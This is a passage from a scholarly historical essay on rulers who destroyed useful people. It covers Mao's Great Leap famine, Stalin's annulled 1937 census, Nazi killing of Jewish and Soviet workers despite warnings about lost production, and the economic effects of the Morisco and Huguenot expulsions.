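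Those numbers can no longer be relied on. The American Political Science Review's *Expression of Concern* (2023) warned that the article might contain errors that made its core findings unreliable, and that the original data were unavailable. Kung had already returned to the question in *The Emperor Strikes Back* (2014) with a different method, comparing alternates with full members who ranked close to the dividing line. Near that line, the gap in grain collection was three times the average gap between the two groups. Ambition therefore remains a plausible motive, but the share of deaths it caused is unknown.

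Terror does not always make officials collect too much. Stalin's police arrested farm officials in large numbers in 1937, but that year's harvest was the largest between the wars. Harrison's *The Soviet economy and the approach of war, 1937-1939* reports that the purge damaged the state's ability to take the grain but had no visible effect on how much farmers grew. China's purge had left most rural officials in place to extract grain from the villages, which may be why the results were so different.

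### A census and an award for rice

The Soviet census of January 1937 counted about 162 million people. In 1934 Stalin had publicly put the population at 168 million, and his planners had expected it to grow rapidly after that. Much of the gap came from the famine of 1932–1933, which had killed millions. The government annulled the census in September 1937 and blamed "enemies of the people" for the low count. The police shot Ivan Kraval, the head of the statistical office, and Olimpy Kvitkin, who had run the census. A new census in 1939 reported just over 170 million people, a total that demographers have since judged too high.

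Fear had not distorted the 1937 count. The statisticians reported a number they must have known would be unwelcome, and it reached Stalin. Harrison makes a similar point about Soviet statistics in general, including output figures. Experts understood why the official figures were too high and proposed corrections, which Stalin and Vyacheslav Molotov, the head of the government, repeatedly blocked. Stalin had accurate information, and by killing the people who supplied it he made sure that their successors would be more careful about reporting unwelcome figures.

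The Khmer Rouge rewarded good news as well as punishing bad. On 30 June 1977 the Communist Party of Kampuchea's Central Committee gave an "Honorary Red Flag" to the districts of Prasot, Kampong Tralach and Tram Kak. The committee praised them for pursuing the party's target of three tons per hectare on poor soil in 1976, while saving enough seed, feeding their people and still sending a great deal of rice to the state. It is unclear whether the districts had really done all this. Other district leaders could see from the award which results the party wanted to hear about.

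The committee attached a less cheerful review of the first half of 1977. It claimed that people had enough to eat and that 95% of them accepted the collective system. But it admitted that drought had hurt the crops, that the yield target was still a problem, and that rations had fallen "a little bit", which had upset people. It told officials to stop weaving sacks and decorating dikes and to move workers into growing potatoes, bananas and pumpkins.

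So the leaders knew that food was short, though probably not how short. They also gave their officials a strong reason not to tell them more. In the same review, they listed repeated failure to solve "the problem of people's living", which included food, as one sign of a hidden enemy, so an official who reported hunger month after month was giving them evidence that he was one.

### Warnings that reached the top

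In July 1959, during a party conference at Lushan, Peng Dehuai warned Mao directly in a private letter. Peng was the defence minister and a veteran commander of the revolution. He praised some of the Leap's achievements, but wrote that exaggeration had become widespread and that officials had been carried away by "petty-bourgeois fanaticism". Mao circulated the letter to the other delegates and attacked Peng in a speech. The party condemned Peng as the leader of an "anti-party clique" and replaced him as minister with Lin Biao. It also began a new campaign against "right opportunists", just as some officials had started to report shortages more honestly.

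Mao already knew part of what Peng was telling him. In April 1959 he had written to rural officials, urging them to ignore impossible targets and report only what they could really harvest, apparently to get more reliable information. But the false figures had also been useful to him. Drawing on the political scientist Thomas Bernstein, whose article on Mao and the famine is subtitled "A Study in Wilfulness", He and Wu note that Mao praised the record yields because he needed them to silence colleagues who opposed the Leap.

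A more charitable reading is that Mao heard the warnings and did not believe them. He had accepted reports that villages were hiding grain, so he could take a shortage as proof of concealment. Peng had also just toured the Soviet bloc and met Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, who disliked the Leap, and Mao suspected a challenge to his leadership. Wintrobe's dilemma applies here too, because when honest officials and plotters all profess loyalty, a ruler cannot easily tell whether a critic is honest or seeking power.

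Even if Mao doubted Peng's motives, he could have checked Peng's claims. He had the means to send people he trusted to the villages, much as Stalin's minister for heavy industry had done with his commissions in 1937. Punishing Peng did not establish how much grain there was and made further warnings less likely, so from then on Mao was partly responsible for his own ignorance.

Missing information therefore explains the first year of the Leap better than what followed. In the autumn of 1958 officials were reporting wildly inflated figures, and Mao may well have believed many of them. The famine was at its worst in 1960, when the average county's death rate reached 28 per thousand, more than twice the normal level. By then Mao had known about the exaggeration for at least a year.

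## Rulers who put other aims first: Nazi Germany

During the Second World War, generals, labour officials and economists warned German leaders in writing that Germany was killing people whose work nobody else could do, and some of their superiors replied in writing. Because these warnings came from people who worked for the regime and mostly shared its aims, German leaders had less excuse for dismissing them than Mao, who could tell himself that Peng Dehuai's warning came from a rival.

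Before the war, the regime dismissed Jewish scientists and company managers. After 1939 it killed or starved millions of people who could have worked for it, while it was short of workers. Historians still argue about why it did this.

### Racial doctrine, planning or food

The historian Ulrich Herbert argued in *Labour and extermination* (1993) that Nazi leaders understood their need for labour but ranked racial ideology above it. In his account, they compromised over how and when to use a despised group only while the war forced them to, and for Jews, work at best postponed death. Herbert does not treat racism as a cover for hidden economic interests. If he is right, an official who showed that a killing would hurt the war effort might have delayed it but could not have stopped it.

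Götz Aly and Susanne Heim gave economics a much more central role in *Vordenker der Vernichtung* (1991, translated as *Architects of Annihilation*). They studied the young economists, statisticians and population experts who advised the occupation authorities in Eastern Europe. These advisers thought the region was poor because too many people lived off too little land. Jews ran many of its small shops and workshops, and the advisers reasoned that if Jews disappeared, peasants could move into the towns and larger firms could replace the small ones. In Aly and Heim's view, plans like these helped turn persecution into mass murder.

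Critics such as the historian Dan Diner thought they had mistaken rationalisations for causes. An economist who starts by counting Jews as surplus has already singled them out by race. *Population Economics and Genocide*, a review of the debate, describes Hans Frank's rule as governor of occupied Poland as an apartheid order in which supposed biology determined what work people could do.

Adam Tooze's *The Wages of Destruction* (2006) stresses the role of food shortages. Germany struggled to feed itself under blockade and cut civilian rations in the spring of 1942. Its food officials then demanded grain from occupied Poland, and they could take more if there were fewer people to feed there. Tooze argues that mass murder and the hunt for workers were less contradictory than they look, because a state short of both food and labour may starve some people to feed others who work. This helps explain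 why the killing in Poland sped up in the middle of 1942. It does not explain why the regime preferred Polish workers to Jewish workers with the same skills, since both groups had to be fed.

### Starvation or production in the ghettos

German officials first argued over this question in the ghettos, the closed districts where they forced the Jews of Polish cities to live from 1939 onwards. The historian Christopher Browning divides the officials into "attritionists", who wanted to starve the inhabitants, and others who wanted to make them work until the leadership found somewhere to send them. Giles Bennett applies the distinction to Warsaw in a chapter of *Arbeit in den nationalsozialistischen Ghettos* (Hensel and Lehnstaedt, 2013).

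The attritionists prevailed in Warsaw in the winter of 1940–1941. Alexander Palfinger ran the office that controlled trade with the ghetto, and he let food in only in exchange for valuables. Deaths from hunger and disease rose to their highest levels yet. In March 1941 a team of German efficiency experts calculated that even at starvation rations the ghetto would need millions in public subsidy. They recommended putting as many of its people to work as possible.

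Aly and Heim later published this report, which suits their argument well because it treats a famine as a budget problem. But it also assumes that the Jews would eventually have to leave Warsaw. It gives advice on how to run the ghetto until then, and its calculations do not concern the decision to get rid of the people there.

An Austrian bank director, Max Bischof, then replaced Palfinger and encouraged production. By the end of 1941 the ghetto had 65,000 workers, and by July 1942 it had 70,000 to 80,000. Its monthly trade with the outside world grew from 2.3 million złoty in August 1941 to more than 16.5 million in July 1942. Although the ghetto had just started to cover its costs, on 22 July the SS, the Nazi organisation that controlled the police and the concentration camps, began deporting the inhabitants to the killing centre at Treblinka.

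Lehnstaedt, in *Generalgouvernement* (2013), gives local interests more weight than Herbert does. He argues that ideology set the final goal, while profit and rivalry between officials decided when the killing reached each region. In eastern Upper Silesia an SS officer, Albrecht Schmelt, ran a network of Jewish labour camps so profitable that the deportations came roughly a year later than in the General Government, the part of occupied Poland that Frank ruled. Frank had little power against the SS, and from the spring of 1942 he pressed for the removal of the Jews because he knew it would please Berlin.

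These findings fit Herbert's thesis better than Lehnstaedt's tone suggests. Schmelt's profits brought a delay, but then Berlin overruled the people making them. Hitler himself also blocked a proposal in early 1941 from Arthur Greiser, who governed an annexed part of western Poland, to send more than 70,000 Jews to work in Germany.

### Soviet prisoners and the labour shortage

Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941 and had captured about 3.35 million soldiers by the end of the year. Around two million of them were dead by February 1942. Most died of hunger, cold and disease in open camps, and German units shot many others. Christian Streit's *Keine Kameraden* (1978) estimates that 3.3 million of the 5.7 million Soviet prisoners taken over the whole war died. Other estimates are as low as about 2.5 million deaths.

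The German army had captured huge numbers of Soviet soldiers at once and had too few trains to move or supply them, but it also chose to let them starve. German planners meant to feed their troops from Soviet farmland, and in November 1941 the army's quartermaster general, Eduard Wagner, told a meeting of senior officers that prisoners who did not work would have to starve.

At first the German leadership did not think it needed Soviet prisoners as workers, because it expected to win within months and send German soldiers back to their factories. When the attack on Moscow failed in the winter of 1941, the soldiers had to stay at the front, and the factories needed workers to replace them while making more weapons than before. Hitler had agreed in October 1941 to use Soviet prisoners in Germany, but by then most of those still alive were too weak to work. At the end of March 1942, only about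 167,000 were working in Germany, one for every twenty men captured in 1941.

In February 1942 Werner Mansfeld, who was responsible for labour in the government's economic planning office, told business representatives that the shortage would not have arisen if Germany had put the prisoners to work in time. He said that 3.9 million had been available and 1.1 million were left. The army had released some of the missing men and kept others to work behind the front, but Mansfeld said that half a million had died between November and January alone.

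These deaths came partly from the German leaders' mistaken belief that the war would be short, which led them to see two million Soviet prisoners as mouths to feed. The food shortage that Tooze stresses probably mattered more here than in any other part of this history. When the war went on longer than expected, the regime treated the surviving Soviet prisoners better, if only enough to get work out of them. The need for workers did much less to improve its treatment of Jews.

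### Warnings about Jewish workers

The army sometimes put other aims ahead of production. In September 1941 its high command ordered units not to use Jews for auxiliary services or give them papers showing that they worked for the army (translated as *Keitel Bans Wehrmacht Contacts with Jews in the East*, 1941). Many units and firms used Jewish workers anyway. By early October Reinhard Heydrich, the head of the security police, was complaining that businesses kept claiming Jews as indispensable and that nobody was trying to find other workers. He feared this would ruin the plan to remove all Jews from the occupied territories.

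In autumn 1941 the SS and police were shooting Jews in the Baltic states. The army's chief quartermaster there protested that arms plants and repair shops were losing skilled workers they could not replace. In December Hinrich Lohse, the region's civilian governor, passed on the protest in *Lohse Orders Halt to Killing of Jewish Skilled Workers* (1941) and asked for the killing of irreplaceable workers to stop. He had also asked his ministry in Berlin whether the police were to kill all Jews regardless of economic needs. The ministry answered on 18 December that, as a matter of principle, economic considerations should play no part.

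The conflict was sharpest in the General Government, where about 340,000 Jews were working for the army in June 1942. According to Lehnstaedt, the army conceded that only half of them were essential to the war, which left the SS free to kill the rest. On 19 July Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, ordered his men to remove the whole Jewish population by the end of the year. The order, published as *The “Final Solution”* (1942), exempted only people in collection camps in five cities.

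General Kurt von Gienanth, the army commander in the General Government, objected in September 1942 in a memorandum to the high command, published as *The Removal of the Jews From Industrial Production*. Earlier orders had told firms to replace Polish and Ukrainian workers with Jews, so that the Poles and Ukrainians could go to work in Germany. Now the SS was taking the Jews away, mostly without warning the army, and the government still wanted to send another 140,000 Poles to Germany. Gienanth set out who was doing the work:

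| Type of work | Jewish workers |
|---|---|
| All industry in the General Government | 300,000 of just over a million, about 100,000 of them skilled |
| Skilled jobs in firms supplying the army | 25% to 100%, depending on the firm |
| Skilled jobs in factories making winter clothing | 100% |
| Reconditioning uniforms in private firms | 22,000 of 22,700 |

All harness production in the General Government and Ukraine, and some of Germany's, depended on metal parts made by one Jewish firm with 168 workers. The army still relied heavily on horses, and the firm fits Kremer's model, in which the output of many people depends on a few. Gienanth expected arms production to fall by 25% to 100% if the Jews left at once. Repair shops would return about 2,500 fewer vehicles to service each month, a drop of roughly a quarter. Training replacements, mostly farm workers, would take from several months to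 a year, and longer for the most skilled jobs.

He wanted the SS to wait until replacements were ready and then take the Jews away in stages, but he did not ask it to spare anyone permanently. He accepted the general policy of getting Jews out of work as fast as the war allowed.

Himmler replied on 9 October 1942, in a letter published in *Jewish Labor during the Holocaust*. He dismissed the tailors, furriers and shoemakers as "so-called armament workers" and said he was moving them into camps, where the SS would fill the army's orders. He threatened ruthless measures against anyone who cited the needs of the arms industry but really wanted to protect Jews or their own business. Jewish workers in what he regarded as real war industries would be moved more gradually, first into separate halls and then into a few closed camp factories, while Poles took over their jobs. He wrote that even there,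 in keeping with Hitler's wish, "the Jews are some day to disappear."

Himmler did not compromise on the goal, but he allowed the most important workers more time. Angrick's *Annihilation Instead of Forced Labor* concludes more broadly that he showed no readiness to compromise. On a visit to Warsaw in January 1943, Himmler found 35,000 to 40,000 Jews still there and gave the local armaments chief until 15 February to move the workers to camps near Lublin. The deadline proved impossible to meet, and on 16 February he declared a concentration camp in Warsaw. The camp at first existed mainly on paper, but it gave the SS formal control of the workers.

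### The Lublin camps, November 1943

In March 1943 the SS set up its own company, Eastern Industries (Osti), to use Jewish labour and confiscated machinery in the General Government. Its workshops were in and around the Lublin district, and many of the workers came from the Warsaw ghetto, which the SS destroyed that spring after its inhabitants revolted. Jewish workers were now making goods for the war in closed camps under SS managers, as Himmler had promised Gienanth.

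On 3 and 4 November 1943 SS and police units shot nearly all the Jewish forced labourers in the camps around Lublin. They killed about 18,400 people at Majdanek, on the edge of the city, about 14,500 at Poniatowa and at least 6,000 at Trawniki. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Operation Harvest Festival* puts the total at about 42,000. The camps still had work to do, and documents from a Nuremberg trial, in the Mazal Library, list the orders they had on hand on 3 November. The SS company Osti had lost most of its workforce, and the SS dissolved it the following March.

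Himmler gave the order soon after prisoners at the killing centre of Sobibór had revolted, and Yad Vashem's *Erntefest* attributes it to his fear that Jews elsewhere would do the same. The fear had some basis, since workers who knew that the SS had killed their families, and would probably kill them too, had little to lose. But security alone does not explain the choice of victims. At Majdanek the guards separated the Jewish prisoners from the others after roll call and shot only the Jews.

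Jewish workers in munitions plants elsewhere in the General Government survived that November. Karay's *Reinforcement Camp Transports from Majdanek* puts the number of Jews in these plants at 22,444 in October 1943, 26,296 in January 1944 and 28,537 in April 1944, when they made up about 16% of the workforce. The SS still treated munitions plants differently from workshops such as tailors' shops, and arms production protected some people for a time. This is the best evidence against any version of Herbert's thesis in which ideology won every dispute. But his thesis would also lead one to expect it if the delay was temporary, as Himmler's letter had said it would be.

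### "Extermination through labour"

Some historians think the contrast between killing people and putting them to work is misleading, because the SS used work to kill. Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, and Otto Thierack, the justice minister, used the phrase "extermination through labour" in 1942 when they discussed handing certain convicts from ordinary prisons over to the concentration camps. The minutes of the Wannsee conference, a meeting of senior officials in January 1942, describe a similar plan for Jews. They would work in the East, where many would die, and the officials would deal "accordingly" with any who survived.

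Historians such as Hermann Kaienburg and Miroslav Kárný regard extermination through labour as a consistent goal of the SS. The death rates make it plausible that this was general policy. At Auschwitz, up to 25,000 of the 35,000 prisoners assigned to the chemical company IG Farben died.

Jens-Christian Wagner disagrees, arguing that the SS exploited some prisoners and systematically murdered others, above all Jews, and that the two groups only partly overlapped. Conditions also differed too much between camps for one programme to explain them. In April 1942 Oswald Pohl, who ran the SS economic office, told camp commandants to set no limit on working hours, but his stated purpose was to maximise output. An SS manager who expected a steady supply of new prisoners could work the current ones to death without meaning to exterminate them, because he did not have to pay to replace them.

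The phrase fits the ghettos even less well. Lehnstaedt estimates that from late 1940 to mid-1942, 80–90% of the Jews who worked in the General Government did so largely by their own decision and for pay in money or food. They had little real choice, since the alternative was usually starvation, but the work kept them alive. The SS and police chief in Warsaw banned wages for Jews in September 1942, after the deportations had begun. The evidence for a deliberate policy is therefore strong for some convicts and for the plan described at Wannsee, but much weaker for the camps and ghettos as a whole.

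### What the leaders knew

Himmler knew what the army expected to lose because he answered its memorandum. Lohse had asked his ministry about the economic costs of killing Jewish workers, so the ministry knew about them too. Ignorance of the kind that may have misled Mao in 1958 therefore cannot explain these decisions.

Himmler might still have thought that General Gienanth was exaggerating. Gienanth's figures were forecasts, and many employers had a selfish interest in keeping their Jewish workers. In July 1941 an SS officer in Posen reported a rumour that the labour ministry paid six marks for each Jewish worker, who cost only 80 pfennigs to keep. Anyone who believed such stories could dismiss the general's warning as an argument made for the firms' benefit. Himmler also promised that deliveries to the army would continue, and in 1942 he may have believed they would.

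He had no such excuse at Lublin a year later. The workers were in SS camps, many of them working for an SS company, so he did not have to rely on an outside firm for the facts. He could not have thought that Poles had already taken over their jobs, since the workshops depended on the people he was about to kill. At most, he misjudged how much the lost goods mattered, and he does not seem to have tried very hard to find out.

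The food explanation is also weak for November 1943. Killing about 42,000 prisoners, most of them chosen for their ability to work, saved very little grain. Tooze's argument best explains the starvation of Soviet prisoners in 1941 and the speed of the deportations in 1942. Herbert's ranking of aims better explains the decision to kill useful Jewish workers whom the SS was already feeding.

### The lost output and the foreign workers

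No one can say how much war production Germany lost by killing these people. In Hensel and Lehnstaedt's volume, Ingo Loose calls it practically impossible to estimate what Jewish forced labour was worth to the German war economy. He judges that its contribution was too small to affect the course of the war, but he attributes this to the regime, whose leaders had long believed they could do without Jewish workers. The small contribution was therefore partly a result of the policy, and does not show that the workers had little to offer.

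By the official German index, total arms output more than tripled between early 1942 and July 1944. Gienanth's repair shops and clothing factories may have suffered badly, but their losses were too small to show up in the total, and the firms making tanks and aircraft in Germany mostly depended on other workers.

Many of those people were foreigners. In March 1942 Hitler put Fritz Sauckel, a regional Nazi leader, in charge of finding labour. Sauckel's officials, with help from the army and police, took people from streets, villages and cinemas across occupied Europe. By August 1944 about 7.6 million foreigners were working in Germany, roughly a quarter of its workforce. Some 5.7 million were civilians and 1.9 million prisoners of war. About 2.8 million came from the Soviet Union and 1.7 million from Poland. According to the introduction to Herbert's *The Army of Millions of the Modern Slave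 State* (1999), public debate often confuses the civilians with the prisoners of war.

Racial doctrine shaped this system too. Poles and Soviet civilians had to wear badges and got worse food and lower pay than western Europeans, and a Polish man could be hanged for sleeping with a German woman. Early Soviet arrivals got so little food that many could not do their work, and employers pressed for better rations.

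Foreign labour filled most of the gap left by German men at the front, but the earlier deaths of Soviet prisoners still deprived Germany of workers it needed. The two million who had died by February 1942 equalled about a quarter of the foreign workforce at its peak. Germany could not have used all of them, since it would have needed trains, guards and food, but even half would have eased the shortage Mansfeld described. Instead, Sauckel spent the next two years rounding up Soviet civilians.

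In the spring of 1944 Hitler finally agreed to bring some 100,000 Jews into Germany to build underground aircraft factories. They were to come from Hungary, which Germany had just occupied. Between May and July the Hungarian authorities and the SS deported around 430,000 Jews, nearly all of them to Auschwitz, where the SS gassed most on arrival.

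## Rulers who accepted the cost: the expulsions of Moriscos and Huguenots

Philip III's ministers knew that expelling the Moriscos would hurt the landlords who lived off their rents, and they had compensation in mind before they announced the decision. Unlike Himmler, who had brushed aside the army's warnings about lost production, they took the warnings seriously enough to plan who should bear the loss, but went ahead anyway. Louis XIV is a weaker example of a ruler who knowingly accepted such a loss, because at first he does not seem to have expected skilled people to leave.

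### Why Spain expelled the Moriscos

The Spanish council of state first decided to expel the Moriscos in 1582, but Philip II never carried out the decision. His son secretly authorised the expulsion in April 1609, according to History Today's *Spain’s Ethnic Cleansing of the Muslim Moriscos*, and over the next four and a half years officials removed about 300,000 people. The kingdom of Valencia suffered most. Ardit puts its population in 1609 at 405,000, of whom 130,000 were Moriscos. Catalonia had only about 4,000 Moriscos, many of whom managed to stay because they had blended in with their Christian neighbours.

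The king's advisers argued for expulsion partly on security grounds. Valencian Moriscos had helped the North African pirates who raided the coast, and officials feared they would also help an Ottoman invasion, though none ever came. In 1607 a committee of three also told the king that Old Christians, meaning families without Muslim ancestors, were dwindling because so many entered religious orders, went to war or sailed for the Americas. The Moriscos, it said, "grow and multiply". Martín de Salvatierra, bishop of Segorbe, had warned in 1587 that they would soon own most of the gold and silver because they earned money and never spent it.

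Faith was the other reason, and historians disagree about how the two reasons were related. Ardit thinks the decision was basically religious, since the Moriscos no longer mattered much in international politics by 1609. Salas (2024), in *La baronía de Castellnovo ante la expulsión de los moriscos*, follows Rafael Benítez, who argues that heresy alone could not justify such a use of royal power. Ministers therefore appealed to reason of state, presenting the Moriscos as potential traitors in league with the Turks or Algiers. If Benítez is right, the security argument partly served to make a religious decision lawful.

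The timing also suggests that the king was concerned about his reputation. In the same month that he authorised the expulsion, Philip agreed a twelve-year truce with the Dutch, Protestant rebels whom Spain had failed to defeat. The truce freed ships and soldiers for the expulsion, but it humiliated a king who claimed to defend the Catholic faith. Salas lists strengthening his image as a defender of the faith among the aims of the expulsion.

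### Six households in every hundred

The viceroy of Valencia published the edict on 22 September 1609. It gave the Moriscos three days to leave. Cuevas Casaña calls this limit derisory in *La población valenciana en la Edad Moderna*, and the authorities later extended it.

The edict also made an exception for six families in a place with a hundred houses, who could stay to preserve the houses, sugar mills, rice harvests and irrigation works, and to explain them to the new settlers. The government had recognised that much of the Moriscos' knowledge was tacit, and thought these families would be enough to pass it on.

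Most of the Moriscos refused to stay. The American historian Henry Charles Lea described how their leaders met and agreed that everyone should go, and declared that anyone who stayed would count as an apostate from Islam. Some men who had been offering large sums for a place among the six now would not stay on any terms their lords could grant. The duke of Gandía, who had a sugar crop to process, tried hard to keep his workers. They asked for the right to practise Islam openly, but the archbishop of Valencia, Juan de Ribera, answered that neither king nor pope could allow that to baptised people.

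The plan failed because the government needed skilled Moriscos to cooperate while it deported their relatives and neighbours. The one concession that might have won their cooperation would have defeated the religious purpose of the expulsion.

Some people at the time thought the Moriscos had little skill worth preserving. Jaume Bleda, a Dominican friar who had campaigned for the expulsion and so had reason to defend it, wrote afterwards that Moriscos were bad ploughmen who fussed over tiny irrigated plots, neglected vines and trees, and stopped work after a few hours. He claimed that some places were already harvesting more wheat without them. An agent of the duke of Gandía also noticed the small plots but drew a different lesson. He reported that a Morisco had thought himself rich with three acres, while the new settlers were getting twenty-three and were still not satisfied.

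### Who paid for the expulsion

The landlords objected too late. According to Salas, the court kept its decision quiet until the ships and troops were ready. Valencian nobles guessed the plan from the movements on the coast and sent envoys to ask the king to reconsider, but the viceroy published the edict before they reached Madrid. Ardit (2010), in *Los moriscos valencianos*, judges the nobles' protest more symbolic than effective, since most then helped with the expulsion. He also reports an older suggestion that some indebted lords saw a chance to rebuild their estates on sounder terms.

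To win the lords over, the Crown let them keep the houses and land that their expelled tenants left behind. It also put pressure on them with a decree of November 1609, which required them to get the fields sown or hand over management of the land to their creditors.

Skill was only part of what the lords stood to lose. In Revista de Historia Moderna's *La expulsión de los moriscos 400 años después* (2009), Josep Torró shows that Muslims in Valencia had long paid higher dues than Christians, owed forced services and could not freely move away. After their compulsory baptism in the 1520s, they asked the emperor Charles V to treat them like other Christians. He replied kindly but did nothing. Torró thinks granting the request would have cost the lords and their creditors almost as much as the expulsion later did. A Christian farmer who knew as much about irrigation would still have been worth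 less to a lord, because the lord could not have demanded as much from him. The fall in rents after 1609 therefore makes the loss of knowledge look larger than it was.

In 1612 Damián Fonseca, a Portuguese friar in Valencia, foresaw that Christian settlers would refuse the terms the Moriscos had lived under, and that the lords could hardly offer easier ones because they had mortgaged their estates so heavily.

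Salas follows one such estate, the barony of Castellnovo, near Segorbe. Between 1594 and 1603 it brought in 12,350 Valencian pounds and paid out 15,710. About 90% of its income was already promised to creditors, whereas other noble houses had typically pledged a quarter to a third. Salas estimates that the barony had around 200 households in 1609 and lost about three-quarters of them in the expulsion. This seemed to complete the financial ruin of its owner, Beatriz de Borja.

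In July 1611 she signed a charter with 87 new settlers. They owed her a sixth of the crop on irrigated land and a tenth on dry land, but for nine years she took no share of the grapes from new vines on dry land. She also promised that they would not inherit the Moriscos' debts. These terms attracted enough people to replace about half of those the Crown had deported. Salas concludes that the expulsion made Castellnovo more profitable for its lords.

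The improvement in the family's income does not show that the land produced more. Salas studied income because no records of the barony's output survive for these years, and part of the improvement came from the Crown's compensation. In 1614 the Crown cut the interest that Valencian lords owed on their loans and helped protect their estates from seizure. Salas writes that creditors ended up as the main losers across the kingdom. One estate could therefore recover even if Valencia as a whole lost.

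### Smaller harvests, but more per person

Chaney and Hornbeck's *Economic dynamics in the Malthusian era* compares production in the districts the Moriscos had left with production in districts that had held few or none. The expulsion serves as a natural experiment because it removed people suddenly, and for reasons that had little to do with how the next harvest would turn out. The comparison is imperfect, since Moriscos had tended to live in drier and more mountainous country.

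Total output fell but output per person rose, as the economist Thomas Malthus would have predicted for a farming society with a fixed amount of land. A simple version of the theory is:

harvest = *A* × land^(1 − *b*) × workers^*b*

Here *A* measures how well people farm, and *b*, a number between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the harvest depends on the number of workers. Suppose *b* is 0.5 and a district has half as many workers as before, even counting new settlers. If the settlers farm as well as the Moriscos did, the harvest falls by 29%, but each worker produces 41% more, because each has twice as much land and can give up the worst of it.

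If the newcomers farm less well and *A* drops by a fifth, the harvest falls by 43%, but output per worker is still 13% higher than before. In this invented example, *A* would have to fall by more than 29% for output per worker to fall. Chaney and Hornbeck's result therefore makes a catastrophic loss of farming skill unlikely, but the extra land per worker could easily have offset a moderate loss.

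In Malthus's theory the gain should not last. Better-fed people marry earlier and have more surviving children, and migrants move in, until there is no more land per person than before. In Valencia, population and output per person in the former Morisco districts did not come back into line with the other districts until as late as 1786, more than 170 years after the expulsion. Chaney and Hornbeck suggest that oppressive institutions and cultural differences may have slowed this return. Ardit's history of the resettlement describes dues that were lighter than the Moriscos had paid but harsher than Christians usually accepted, and tenants rose against them in 1693. Settlers who had to give the lord much of any extra harvest had less reason to come, or to stay and raise a large family.

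Output per person is also a poor guide to how well people lived. *Une perspective malthusienne du repeuplement après l’expulsion des Morisques d’Espagne, 1610-1800* (Marco-Gracia and Guerrouche, 2020) uses wills to compare village wealth and finds that resettled villages were poorer than those that had not needed resettling. The resettled villages also lost a larger share of their people to migration. This study and Chaney and Hornbeck's can both be right if landlords or others took much of the surplus, though the two may also cover different places.

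Tithes, the share of the crop that farmers owed the church, show individual districts more closely. Ardit adjusted the tithes of the archbishopric of Valencia for the price of wheat. Bidders usually bought the right to collect them four years at a time, so the figures reflect expected harvests and lag somewhat behind actual ones. In the southern mountains, production in the former Morisco areas dropped for about fifty years and then caught up with the trend in nearby Christian areas. The former Morisco areas did this with fewer people, as their share of the region's population fell from 34% in 1609 to 22% in 1713. Ardit suspects that the settlers farmed more efficiently, but they may have had more land.

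Sugar and rice, two of the activities that the edict had tried to protect, fared very differently. La Safor, the county around Gandía, went through a much worse crisis than neighbouring La Costera, most probably because its sugar cane was hard to revive. In Kremer's terms, making sugar is more fragile than growing wheat because it involves a longer chain of tasks. Rice, however, became the main source of very rapid farm growth in the counties along the river Júcar. If the Moriscos took any special knowledge of rice with them, the loss did not stop others from expanding the crop.

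Ardit also cites prices as evidence that the expulsion did not cripple farming. If it had, food prices should have risen, but the historian Earl Hamilton found that farm prices in Valencia fell over the next two years. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the expulsion also reduced demand for food by removing nearly a third of the population.

The expulsion came too late to have started Spain's decline, although nineteenth-century liberals blamed it. José Muñoz y Gaviria wrote in 1861 that the country had lost its most productive farmers, traders and manufacturers and had not fully recovered in two and a half centuries. But Prados de la Escosura, Álvarez-Nogal and Santiago-Caballero, in *Growth Recurring in Preindustrial Spain*, place the collapse of Spanish growth in the 1570s, more than thirty years before the expulsion, and connect it with the cost of Spain's imperial ambitions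 in Europe. The expulsion may still have deepened the trouble in Valencia and Aragon.

### France after 1685

In October 1685, Louis XIV revoked the Edict of Nantes, which had protected French Protestants since 1598. According to the economic historian Warren Scoville, cited in Hornung (2014), *Immigration and the Diffusion of Technology*, Louis assumed that only debtors and people without property or special skills would run away, since everyone else had too much to lose. About 200,000 people fled, many of them skilled craftsmen.

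In 1685 Louis misjudged the cost more than he accepted it, but within a few years his government could no longer plead ignorance. In a memorandum usually dated to December 1689, Vauban gave figures for the losses he had been complaining about. He estimated that 80,000 to 100,000 people had left, taking 30 million livres in cash. They had also taken crafts previously unknown to foreigners, which had earned France a great deal abroad. By his count, the enemy's fleets had gained 8,000 or 9,000 of the kingdom's best sailors, and its armies had gained 500 or 600 officers and 10,000 to 12,000 seasoned soldiers. He asked the king to restore the Edict of Nantes and invite the refugees home.

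Vauban had no census of refugees and was arguing for a change of policy, so his round numbers are best read as informed guesses. Modern estimates are higher than his total. With France at war, he framed his argument around the army, the navy and the treasury, which the king cared about. But Louis kept his policy, and French Protestants did not gain legal recognition until 1787.

Later writers made the loss sound ruinous. Voltaire wrote that nearly 50,000 families left within three years and took French arts, manufactures and wealth to foreigners. The German economist Friedrich List called the revocation an "insane measure" and traced Germany's first progress in manufacturing to it.

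Scoville challenged this tradition in a 1960 book. He accepted that French industry and trade did badly for decades after 1685, but he thought the emigration explained only a small part of this. France fought two long wars against most of its neighbours between 1688 and 1714. Taxes rose, the government tampered with the currency, and terrible harvests in 1693 and 1709 left people with little to spend on cloth. Most Protestants stayed, converted in name and kept working, and in many trades Catholics could do the same jobs.

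Scoville's case is strong for France as a whole. The refugees were such a small share of the population that their absence could have outweighed two wars and a famine only if skill was unusually concentrated among them. His case is much weaker for hard-hit towns such as Sedan, because Diebolt and Huesler found lower industrial employment in places with heavy losses. If the jobs missing from Sedan moved to a Catholic town, France lost less than Sedan did. A comparison between French districts cannot show how much of the work moved and how much disappeared.

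### What Prussia gained

Three weeks after the revocation, Frederick William, the ruler of Brandenburg-Prussia, invited the Huguenots to settle in his territories, which had never recovered from the Thirty Years' War of 1618–1648 and the plague that came with it. He offered the refugees abandoned houses, business loans, freedom from the guilds and fifteen years without most taxes. From February 1686 he began turning away the unskilled. Between 16,000 and 20,000 Huguenots came to a country of about 1.5 million people, and by the early eighteenth century they made up as much as a fifth of Berlin's population.

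Hornung asked whether their skills still made a difference a century later. Prussia was the only country that kept exact lists of its Huguenots, so he could calculate their share of each town's population in 1700. He then used a government register of 1802 that recorded the workers, looms, raw materials and output of 750 textile manufactories. In simplified form, his equation is:

ln(output) = *a* + *b*₁ ln(workers) + *b*₂ ln(looms) + *b*₃ ln(materials) + *c* × (Huguenot share in 1700)

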